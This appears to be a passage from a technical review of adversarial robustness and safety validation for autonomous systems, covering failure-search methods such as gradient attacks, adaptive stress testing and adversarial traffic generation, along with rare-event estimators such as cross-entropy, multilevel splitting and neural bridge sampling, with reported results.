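A network's accuracy in random noise can rise while its accuracy under attack falls. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) changed adversarial training so that the most extreme attacked pictures counted for less. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest random noise they tried rose from 77.0 per cent with standard adversarial training to 80.6 per cent with their version. Accuracy under a gradient attack fell from 45.8 to 32.5 per cent, so a developer who chose the network with the lower failure rate in noise would choose the one that is easier to attack.

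### Why a low failure rate guarantees no safe distance

The isoperimetric inequality gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, but no lower bound. Suppose a system has one standard normal disturbance, x, and fails only if x is between 0.5 and 0.5 plus one billionth. Its failure probability is 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about the same as for a system that fails whenever x exceeds 6.2. An attacker who knows where the failure lies needs a disturbance of half a standard deviation in the first system and more than six in the second. Such a narrow failure interval may be hard to find, but the failure probability doesn't show where it is.

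Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) produced this situation in a trained network in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). The network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points. A gradient search then found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. The search stayed on that sphere, so every misclassified point it found could have come up in the random test. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

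A version of the isoperimetric inequality for spheres limits the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error to roughly −Φ⁻¹(m)/√n, where m is the error rate and n is the number of dimensions. The network made no errors on the ten million test points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is at most about 3 in 10 million, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate the limit is 0.22, and the errors were somewhat closer than that. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose errors they could analyse exactly. They estimated its error rate at 10⁻¹¹ or lower, yet more than half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range required for it to make no errors. With unlimited training data, a network of the same design learnt the task perfectly.

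Random testing misses such errors because it almost never moves far enough in the right direction. For a flat boundary at distance D, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that a random change of length up to R crosses it with probability at most

½ (1 − D²/R²)^(n/2).

For a picture with 2,700 values and random changes up to five times as long as the shortest attack, the formula for a flat boundary limits the chance of an error to about 6 × 10⁻²⁵. They also tested networks that tell pairs of German traffic signs apart in pictures of this size. Small attacks worked on 77 per cent of the test pictures. For each vulnerable picture they then tried 2,000 random changes. Changes up to twice as long as the attack caused an error on 0.36 per cent of these pictures, changes up to five times as long on 5 per cent, and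 changes up to ten times as long on 36 per cent. Random changes are therefore a poor way to find the weakness, but they work far more often than the formula allows, either because the real boundaries curve or because the attack overestimated the distance to them.

Results from spheres do not carry over directly to photographs. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contains 1 per cent of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with a 0.7 per cent error rate had errors at a distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate required. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Many theorems about natural pictures assume that the pictures in a class spread smoothly through the space of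 possible images. The classes measured in the paper occupy a share of that space that shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises, so the theorems predict nothing about them.

Attacks still became easier at higher resolution. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust networks on 90 per cent of pictures fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20. The total length of the change grew, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or network design explains the trend. Their objection does not affect the inequality that Ford and colleagues use, which assumes only Gaussian noise around a single picture.

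A classifier that makes no errors on natural images can still be vulnerable to attack. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives limits on robustness that apply to every classifier. If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each by ε can turn both into the same image, and any label the classifier gives that image is wrong for one of the originals.

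### Other disturbances and restricted attackers

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) extends the inequality to Gaussian noise that is larger in some directions than in others, and to other measures of distance. But many disturbances that matter to a vehicle are not Gaussian. When Ford and colleagues added severe artificial fog to the CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinary network labelled 77 per cent of them correctly. An adversarially trained network labelled only 44 per cent correctly, although it was harder to attack and did better in Gaussian noise.

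The half-space formula also assumes that the attacker can change every pixel in the best direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that if the attacker can use only k directions, picked at random from the n available, the distance to the nearest error grows by a factor of about √(n/k) for a flat or gently curved boundary. In the example with 3,072 values, an attacker limited to 31 random directions, or 1 per cent of them, needs a change of about 2.3 instead of 0.23, which is still less than half the length of the noise. With a single random direction, the attacker typically needs about 13, more than twice the length of the noise. A sticker on a road sign is a different case, because it can change only the pixels it covers, but the attacker chooses where it goes and what is printed on it.

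## Simulation experiments: searching for failures by optimisation

An attacker who looks for the nearest misread picture needs a number that falls as the error comes closer, and a way to push it down. A tester who wants to make a whole vehicle fail in a simulator can work in the same way, using the robustness score. Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem:

minimise ρ(x) over all disturbance sequences x,

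and the search can stop at the first score of zero or below.

The braking car's score falls by about 0.7 metres with each additional consecutive reading above 30 metres and stays flat between these drops. For example, raising the first error from 0.5 to 0.9 metres does not change the score, and neither does a seventh error of 10 metres if the first reading was right. Search methods differ mainly in how they handle these flat stretches and drops, and in how much information about the system they require.

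### Following the gradient

*Projected gradient descent* suits a tester who can calculate how the score responds to every part of the disturbance. It repeats one step:

x ← Π[x − η ∇ρ(x)]

The gradient ∇ρ(x) gives how fast the score rises with each component of x, and η is the step size. The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest disturbance the tester allows.

For camera images, testers often use only the sign of the gradient. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a stopped vehicle from a picture, and the tester allows each pixel value to change by up to 0.03. Each step changes every value by 0.01 in whichever direction increases the estimated distance, and the projection cuts any total change above 0.03 back to that limit. This requires white-box access to the network. It also produces only a component-level failure, a wrong distance for one picture, and the braking car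 avoids a collision even after six wrong distances in a row.

To aim at the crash itself, the tester needs a differentiable simulator, which can calculate derivatives through a whole run. The chain rule multiplies one factor for every time step, so the gradient can become uselessly large or small in long runs. A hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000, and a hundred factors of 0.9 to about 0.00003. Abrupt decisions are also a problem, because the braking rule switches from no braking to full braking at a reading of 30 metres. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the search stays where it started. A tester can replace the switch with a smooth curve during the search, then replay any crash with the original rule. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which trains driving software against an adversary, avoids gradients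 through the simulator for both reasons.

### Searching without gradients

Black-box optimisers run a complete disturbance sequence, read off the score and choose another sequence. Simulated annealing makes a random change to the current sequence x and always accepts the new one, x′, if its score is no higher. It accepts a worse one with probability

exp(−β [ρ(x′) − ρ(x)])

With β = 2 per metre, the search has a 25 per cent chance of accepting a change that raises the braking car's score by 0.7 metres. This lets it escape dead ends. It can also cross the flat stretches, because it always accepts a change that leaves the score the same.

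Evolutionary search keeps a population of sequences. In each round it discards those with the highest scores, combines parts of the others and adds random changes.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulators that are slow to run. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, and the model gives every untried sequence a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). A common rule is to run the sequence with the lowest μ(x) − κσ(x), then refit the model. With κ = 2, a sequence with a predicted score of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 1.5 is run before one with a predicted score of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.3, because it is more likely to be a failure.

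These methods need only the final score, so they also work when the simulator's internal state is hidden. Corso and colleagues explain their main weakness, which is that the space of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. With ten possible errors per reading, seven readings allow ten million sequences, and a hundred readings allow 10¹⁰⁰. The Gaussian process, the usual statistical model in Bayesian optimisation, also scales poorly to many dimensions and many samples. Testers have therefore fitted separate models to promising regions, or searched a random low-dimensional slice of the space.

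### Planning a path to failure

Path-planning methods also use what happens during a run. The best-known, the *rapidly exploring random tree*, stores the states the simulation has reached. For the braking car, a state is a distance and a speed. The method picks a random target state, finds the stored state nearest to it, and looks for a disturbance that leads from there towards the target. It simulates one step with that disturbance, stores the new state and picks another target. The stored states form a tree that spreads through the state space until a branch reaches a collision.

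The tester must be able to read the simulator's state and return to an earlier one, at least by replaying the same disturbances. The benefits are that many sequences share their opening steps and that the tree shows which states the search has covered. One stopping rule is to end the test when new branches no longer add much coverage.

The method depends on how "nearest" is defined, which for the braking car means weighing metres against metres per second. It also wastes effort on states that no disturbance can reach. The braking car never speeds up, so if the targets include speeds up to 30 metres per second, a third of them are out of reach and keep drawing the search to the same edge of the tree. Corso and colleagues describe a variant that grows the tree backwards from a collision. It was better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control, but it took more computing and required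 a simulator that can start in any state.

### Learning a policy

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy, a rule that picks the next disturbance from the current state. The policy πθ is usually a neural network with parameters θ that outputs a probability distribution over disturbances. After each run, the simplest version of the algorithm adds up the rewards, G, and adjusts the parameters:

θ ← θ + α G Σ ∇ log πθ(xₜ | sₜ)

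where α is the step size. Disturbances from runs with high rewards become more probable. The simulator only has to reset and step forward, and the method tolerates randomness that the tester does not control. It can do without the simulator's state if the policy receives the history of past disturbances instead. But it can need a very large number of runs, its training is sometimes unstable, and it learns little if rewards come only with a failure.

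### Adaptive stress testing

A search for any failure often returns a far-fetched one, such as the seven 10-metre errors in a row. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the test as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step choices. The state s describes the tested system and its environment. The action is the disturbance x, and the simulator determines the next state. The reward is:

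- log p(x | s) at every step before the end;
- a constant R_E, zero or more, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the step rewards add up to the log-likelihood of the whole disturbance sequence. All failures receive the same final reward, so the failure with the highest total is the most likely one. The miss distance matters only until the search finds a failure. Before then, it shows which of two safe runs came closer to failing.

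In the braking car example, we set R_E to 0. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres, so the log-density of an error x is −x²/8 plus a constant, which we leave out because it is the same for every reading. The frozen sensor's seven errors, from 0 to 5.9 metres, are just large enough to cause a crash. Their squares add up to 88.8, so the total reward is −11.1. Seven errors of 10 metres also cause a crash, but their total reward is −87.5, so the search ranks them lower.

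A run with no errors, however, loses nothing for unlikely disturbances and 4.3 for its miss distance. Its total of −4.3 is higher than either crash's score, so a search with this reward would favour runs with no sensor errors. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require a large enough gap between R_E and −d. In their aircraft tests every miss is at least 100 feet, so with distances in feet the penalty outweighs the log-densities of the near-collisions they describe, which range from about −8 to −43. In a test with cars, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, set the penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance, which would give the error-free run a score of −14,300.

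#### Aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They had it only as a compiled program, so they steered the simulator through its random seeds. Their algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of seed sequences. At each node, it follows the seed with the highest value of

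Q + c √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average total reward after that seed, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the node. The second term, weighted by c, favours seeds with few trials. As visits accumulate, the algorithm adds new random seeds, up to about 25 at a node with 100 visits. From each new node it completes the run with random seeds, then updates the averages along the branch. It returns the best run it has found.

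The simulated pilots' intended manoeuvres were drawn at random from a model fitted to US radar data. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft, all likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With 2,000 iterations per start, their search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of the 100 starts. Monte Carlo testing with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions from 25 of 100 starts.

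The 18 per cent is the search's success rate from dangerous starts. Lee and colleagues cite a Monte Carlo study of nearly six million encounters in which a later prototype had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000.

Many of the near-collisions required a rare coincidence, such as two aircraft crossing in altitude just before a pilot responded. The three-aircraft tests revealed a more useful failure. ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and flew at the same vertical rate while converging. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

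Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators on the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, the older system in service. The search rewarded runs in which only one system failed, and they kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starts. ACAS X alone failed in 28 runs, from 10 starts, and TCAS alone failed in 39 runs, from 22 starts. They found it reassuring that these results agree with Monte Carlo studies in which ACAS X is safer. The agreement is only qualitative, since the counts depend on how the search distributed its effort. Comparing starts is fairer than comparing runs, because ten runs from one start may be variants of one failure.

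#### A pedestrian crossing

Koren and colleagues moved the method to a car that approaches a crossing at 25 miles per hour. At every step, the search chose each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The car's simple driving model ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. They compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances:

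| Pedestrians, by distance from the middle of the car's lane | Simulator steps: tree search, average to first collision | Simulator steps: deep reinforcement learning | Best total reward: tree search | Best total reward: deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 2 m | 4.9 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One, at 4 m | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two, at 2 m and 5 m | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

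Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needs less than 1 per cent of the steps that tree search needs. They multiply the tree-search step counts by 100 to allow for repeating the search, and even then the figure for the second scenario is 43 per cent. Without the multiplication, tree search reached a collision in that scenario in far fewer steps than deep reinforcement learning. The rewards are stronger evidence for deep reinforcement learning, which found a better-scoring failure in all three scenarios. Part of the gap in rewards comes from small sensor errors that tree search failed to remove, but a gap remains when those errors are counted as zero.

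The reward in this experiment is also only a proxy for likelihood. Each step's reward is −log(1 + M) instead of log p(x | s), where M is the number of standard deviations between the disturbance and the expected one. Two steps with M = 1 have the same total reward as one step with M = 3 and one with M = 0, but they are 33 times as likely under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume. The failure with the highest reward may therefore not be the most likely one.

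Engineers have since used adaptive stress testing on the planning software of a commercial truck. The 2025 review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* also lists applications to flight management systems and large language models.

### Turning other drivers into adversaries

Much recent work starts from recorded traffic and changes the path of another vehicle to make it hit the tested car. *AdvSim* (2021) altered the recorded paths directly while keeping them physically plausible. In some scenes it could not cause a crash, for example because the tested software changed lanes in time.

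A path can be physically possible and still be one that no driver would take. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021), which introduced the STRIVE method, therefore searched within a model of traffic learned from data. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) shows the size of the problem. An adversary without a model of human driving caused about 21 per cent more collisions with the tested car than one with such a model, but with 45 times as many lane changes.

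*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* gives a formula for the balance between realism and danger. If p(y) is the probability of a path y in normal traffic and J(y) is the total reward that the tested car earns when it meets that path, the ideal adversary picks y with probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(−J(y)/τ)

Suppose an ordinary path has probability 0.9 and gives the tested car a reward of 10, while an aggressive path has probability 0.1 and gives it a reward of 2. Lowering τ from 4 to 1 raises the adversary's chance of taking the aggressive path from 45 to 99.7 per cent. The logarithm of the formula is log p(y) − J(y)/τ, which resembles the total reward in adaptive stress testing, where a log-likelihood is added to a term for how badly the tested car does.

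*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) forces the collision instead of rewarding it. Its generator turns random noise into a path in small steps, each making the path more like recorded driving. After each step, the method projects the path onto the set of paths that hit the tested car at a chosen point, angle and severity, using derivatives of a simple model of the vehicle's motion. This reverses the roles in projected gradient descent, where the step leads towards failure and the projection keeps the disturbance plausible.

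They compared it with STRIVE and with CCDiff and SAFE-SIM, two generators that use a cost to steer paths towards the desired behaviour. These are the results for eight-second runs on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving:

| Method | Scenes with a collision | Distance from recorded driving (lower is more realistic) |
|---|---|---|
| CCDiff | 4.0% | 0.49 |
| STRIVE | 20.8% | 0.83 |
| SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 0.63 |
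| CCFM | 46.4% | 0.78 |

The last column compares how the vehicles accelerate and how abruptly their acceleration changes. On nuPlan, another dataset, CCFM's collision rate was 83.1 per cent against 42.1 for SAFE-SIM, and the two were equally realistic. Most of the gain comes from the projection. On nuScenes, the same generator caused collisions in 8.2 per cent of scenes by itself, 10.2 per cent with a cost function and 46.4 per cent with the projection. The projection still doesn't guarantee a collision, because the tested car reacts and the road may leave no suitable path.

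Other recent generators add a vehicle instead of altering an existing one. *Adv-BMT* (2025) does this and counts the new vehicle's collisions with bystanders as a sign of poor realism. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) constructs the moment of impact, then generates the traffic that leads up to it.

### Crashes that no driver could have avoided

A high collision rate may reflect the adversary's behaviour more than the tested car's. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian in two of their three scenarios, where the pedestrian turned towards the car. Only the 4-metre scenario suggested a repair, which was to make the car watch for people who have not yet stepped off the kerb.

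One reply is to look for likely failures. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, 2020) argue that no vehicle can avoid every possible accident, so the likely ones deserve attention first. This removes many absurd cases, but a likely crash can still be unavoidable. Koren and colleagues were already searching for likely failures when they found the two that were the pedestrian's fault. They proposed counting only collisions that the car is responsible for, which requires a formal definition of blame.

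Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, supply one. They replay each collision with the adversary's path unchanged and put a model of a careful, competent driver, based on a United Nations regulation, in control of the tested car. If that driver avoids the crash, they attribute it to the tested software. They applied this test to their own generator, CARS, and to three others:

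| Method | Collisions the careful driver avoids | Time steps with implausible motion by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Interception rule modelled on CAT, an earlier generator | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SAFE-SIM | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

By this standard, more than nine in ten of STRIVE's collisions reveal no fault in the software. However, the standard's careful driver can brake but not steer, which suits a vehicle ahead better than one that cuts across. On roundabouts, the share for CARS fell to 57.5 per cent. With two other driver models, the original 88.7 per cent became 79.7 and 97.1 per cent. The reward that Xiao and colleagues list is for closing in on the car and hitting it, and does not directly include blame. The high share probably comes from the adversary's steady, plausible approach, which gives a careful driver time to respond.

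Other researchers make the search consider whether the tested car could avoid a crash. *FREA* (2024) trains its adversary with an estimate of whether the car still has a safe way out, and *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) adjusts a generator so that at least one safe response remains. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) grades difficulty partly by how few safe paths are left. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) checks the last two seconds before impact against fixed limits, including braking at 6.5 metres per second squared, and treats a positive result as only weak evidence of a correctable fault.

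Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. Their results suggest that some were avoidable, because the collision rate on nuScenes was 51.6 per cent with a simple car-following planner and 36.1 per cent with one that plans evasive manoeuvres.

### Mode collapse and the choice of score

A search for the most likely failure has one best answer, so mode collapse can occur even when the search works perfectly. For the system that fails above 4 and below −3, the most likely failure is at −3. Every successful search will return that failure, so the engineer will not learn about the failures above 4. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer make the same criticism of adaptive stress testing.

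The tester can repair the fault and search again, or start from many different situations, as Lee and colleagues did. The tester can also penalise failures that resemble earlier ones. Increasing τ in the formula for the ideal adversary keeps more of the variety of normal traffic. None of these measures ensures that the search finds every mode, so some researchers sample from the whole failure distribution instead.

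The score also determines which failures a search can find. An adversary rewarded only for collisions gains nothing by forcing the tested car off the road, so software trained against it may still be prone to leaving the road. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* therefore uses the car's whole driving reward, which also covers leaving the road and slow progress. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to include a failure's severity as well as its likelihood.

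Sometimes no good distance measure exists. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, removed the distance between car and pedestrian from the reward. Until it finds a failure, the search is then rewarded only for likely disturbances, which can lead it away from failure, much as the error-free run scored higher than both crashes in the braking example. They used go-explore, which first explores with a tree search and then trains a policy on what it has found. Go-explore found failures in crossing scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods could not.

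A search that finds no failure does not show that none exists, whatever score it optimises. Lee and colleagues searched from 100 two-aircraft starting configurations and found no near-collision from 82 of them. They could not tell whether none was possible in those cases or the algorithm had missed one.

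## Simulation experiments: estimating how often rare failures occur

To estimate a failure probability, a tester has to find the failures that matter and know how likely the tests were to find them. Importance sampling uses that likelihood to correct the estimate, but a good proposal distribution requires samples of failures, which the tester doesn't have at the start. Some methods work toward failures through a series of near-misses, and others use failures from weaker versions of the system or from a rough model of it. All of these methods can produce estimates that look precise but are wrong.

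### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method moves the proposal towards failure a little at a time. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as bell curves with any centre, starts from the disturbance model, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of disturbances from the current proposal and run the system on each.
2. Find the score that separates the worst few per cent of the runs from the rest. This is a temporary threshold. If it is below zero, use zero.
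3. Give each run at or below the threshold its importance weight, p(x)/q(x).
4. Make the member of the family that best fits the weighted runs the new proposal.

Once the threshold reaches zero, a fresh batch from the last proposal gives the importance-sampling estimate.

Suppose a system fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4, and the threshold selects the worst tenth of a batch. In the first batch, the worst tenth lies above 1.28 and averages 1.76, so the proposal's centre moves from 0 to 1.76. In the second batch, the worst tenth lies above 3.04 and has a weighted average of 3.32, which becomes the next centre. A quarter of the draws from there are failures, and their weighted average is 4.23, close to the theoretically recommended centre. The tester can reach this value without knowing beforehand where the failures are.

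O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the method to a complete driving system, including a neural network that steered from camera images. The car drove along 2 kilometres of simulated Californian motorway with five other cars, which were controlled by a network trained to imitate recorded drivers. The disturbance consisted of 404 of that network's weights plus the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, so it could change how the traffic drove as well as where it started. The score was the smallest time to collision in the run, and the rare event was a score below a threshold of a fraction of a second.

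The first test used a car with laser range measurements instead of a camera. In 1.3 million Monte Carlo runs, the time to collision fell below 0.14 seconds 12.4 times per million. With 100,000 runs, the cross-entropy method estimated 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9, and Monte Carlo testing estimated 20 with a standard error of 14.1. But this comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used to find the cross-entropy method's proposal distribution. Monte Carlo testing with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5, so it would have been better for a single estimate.

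The camera car experiment gave stronger evidence for the method. Finding the proposal distribution took only 20,000 runs, and another 50,000 gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 per million for Monte Carlo testing with 50,000 runs.

O'Kelly and colleagues report finding 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as Monte Carlo testing, far below the factor of thousands in the one-dimensional example. With about 500 dimensions the importance weights become unstable, so they limited the proposal's shift in each network weight to 0.01. Within those limits, the proposal produced scenarios in which the tested car was boxed in and the cars behind it started 20 per cent faster.

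All four estimates for the camera car were lower than the Monte Carlo ones, by a third to just over a half. The four estimates come from the same runs and have wide error bars, so the gap may be due to chance. But a proposal that rarely samples some of the dangerous situations would produce the same pattern.

Delecki and colleagues found this mistake when testing a controller that balances a pendulum, which can fall to the left or to the right. The controller's true failure probability was about 2 in 100,000. In ten trials of 50,000 runs, a version of the cross-entropy method pushed the pendulum in one direction only. Its estimates were on average 54 per cent too low, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The Monte Carlo estimates had a standard deviation of 99 points, so a tester who judged the two methods by how well their trials agreed would have wrongly trusted the cross-entropy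 method.

The estimate also depends on the traffic model. O'Kelly and colleagues built theirs from recordings of human drivers among other human drivers, which contain no data on how people behave around an autonomous car. An error in the traffic model changes the estimate, but the standard error does not account for it.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. If L₁ > L₂ > … > 0 are levels of the robustness score, then

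P_fail = P(ρ ≤ L₁) × P(ρ ≤ L₂ given ρ ≤ L₁) × … × P(ρ ≤ 0 given the level before).

In the braking car example, each further bad reading lowers the car's score, so the first level can be one bad reading, the second two, and so on up to seven. The conditional probabilities are the seven chances given earlier (0.5, 0.31, 0.16, 0.068, 0.024, 0.0068 and 0.0016), and their product is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A tester estimates each factor separately and multiplies the results. With N independent runs per level, the squared relative error of a factor p is (1 − p)/(Np), and when the errors are small, their sum is approximately the squared relative error of the product. The sum over the seven factors is 833/N, so a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 83,000 runs per level, or 580,000 in all. Monte Carlo testing would take 240 billion runs to reach the same error. Three quarters of the squared error comes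 from the last factor, 0.0016. An extra level would reduce that error, but the braking car's score has no value between six and seven bad readings.

The difficulty is getting runs that have already reached a level. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the system on N random disturbances and keep those at or below the first level. Their share is the first factor.
2. Copy the survivors until there are N again.
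3. Change each copy by many small random steps. Accept or reject each step so that the copies follow the disturbance model, and always reject a step that takes the score back above the level.
4. Lower the level and repeat, until the level is zero.

Step 3 is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which samples from a distribution by taking a long random walk through it. Adaptive versions choose each level from the scores, for instance so that a tenth of the runs are kept. Engineers use a closely related method called subset simulation. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that included industry interviews, practitioners already use subset simulation and Markov chain methods to test driving systems, and name high-dimensional scenarios as the main obstacle.

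### Neural bridge sampling

Hard levels waste information, because a run just above the level counts for as little as one far above it. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace them with a gradual penalty. They sample from a series of distributions

pₖ(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−βₖ max(ρ(x), 0))

with β₀ = 0 and each βₖ larger than the last. At β₀ this is the disturbance model. With β = 1 per metre, the braking car's error-free run, which stops 4.3 metres short, keeps 1.4 per cent of its original weight, while a crash keeps all of it.

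Let Zₖ be the total weight left at stage k, so that Z₀ = 1. Then

P_fail = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of failures among samples from p_K).

*Bridge sampling* estimates each ratio from the samples at both stages, k − 1 and k. With Δ = βₖ − βₖ₋₁, the ratio is the average of exp(−Δ max(ρ, 0)/2) over the samples from stage k − 1, divided by the average of exp(+Δ max(ρ, 0)/2) over those from stage k. This works well if the two distributions overlap. To increase the overlap, a neural network transforms each distribution into something close to a standard bell curve. The random walk also uses the gradient of the score to move towards failure. In theory, the advantage over Monte Carlo testing grows roughly as 1/(P (log P)²).

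Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 for the rarest events. The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials. For the two racing agents, the error includes only the spread of the estimates, because the true probability was uncertain.

| System | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
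|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The rockets had to land within 15 metres of a target in gusty wind, with the gusts described by 100 numbers. Neither rocket met the design threshold of less than one failure in 100,000 landings. Neural bridge sampling was precise enough to show this for Rocket 1, but Monte Carlo testing was not. The two racing agents had nearly the same average reward, 903 and 899, but one failed about two and a half times as often as the other.

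Other researchers had formally proved that the hill-climbing car's controller succeeds from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the controller sometimes failed. The failures occupied a thin, curved region. Random walks explored this region so slowly that multilevel splitting did worse than plain counting.

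The theory behind neural bridge sampling assumes that the walks have explored each distribution thoroughly, but the output doesn't show whether they have. Both methods also rely on near-misses to lead them to the failures. Suppose the system that fails above 4 also fails between −1.001 and −1, and the scores of nearby values don't indicate this. The narrow interval has a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than seven times that of the failures above 4. But 1,000 initial runs will miss it about four times in five, and the later stages then move away from it, so the tester reports a failure rate of 3.2 in 100,000 when the true rate is 27 in 100,000.

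### Learning from weaker agents

Both approaches need a score that varies smoothly enough to follow. Uesato and colleagues had only a yes or no. One of their systems was a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stand, and a failure was a fall. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical final version fell once in 110,000 episodes, too seldom to learn from. Earlier in training it had fallen often, so they used those falls:

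1. During training, record each episode's starting conditions, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the chance of failure, f(x), from a start x and the stage of training. Then set the stage to the end.
3. Draw a start from the ordinary distribution and keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise draw again. This costs almost nothing, because it does not use the simulator.
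4. Run the agent from each start kept. Count a failure as Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over ordinary starts.

The square root comes from the best proposal derived earlier. In the example with two equally common starts, one that always fails and one that fails once in a hundred runs, the tester keeps every draw of the first and a tenth of the draws of the second, so Z is 0.55. A failure from the first start counts as 0.55, and a failure from the second counts as 5.5. On average this gives 0.505, the true failure probability. Multiplying all the predictions by the same constant would not change the estimate, because the constant cancels, so the predictor only has to get the relative danger of different starts right.

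To find a single failure, they drew many starts and ran the one with the highest predicted risk. They tried this on five humanoids and on five agents that drove a simulated racing car, where a failure was hitting a wall. These are the median results, with the estimation target being an answer within a factor of three, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Improvement |
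|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the probability, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the probability, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Estimation gains much less than search because a search needs to find only one dangerous start, whereas an estimate has to cover all of them. The gain for the humanoid search was also smaller when measured in computing time, at 61 times including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor.

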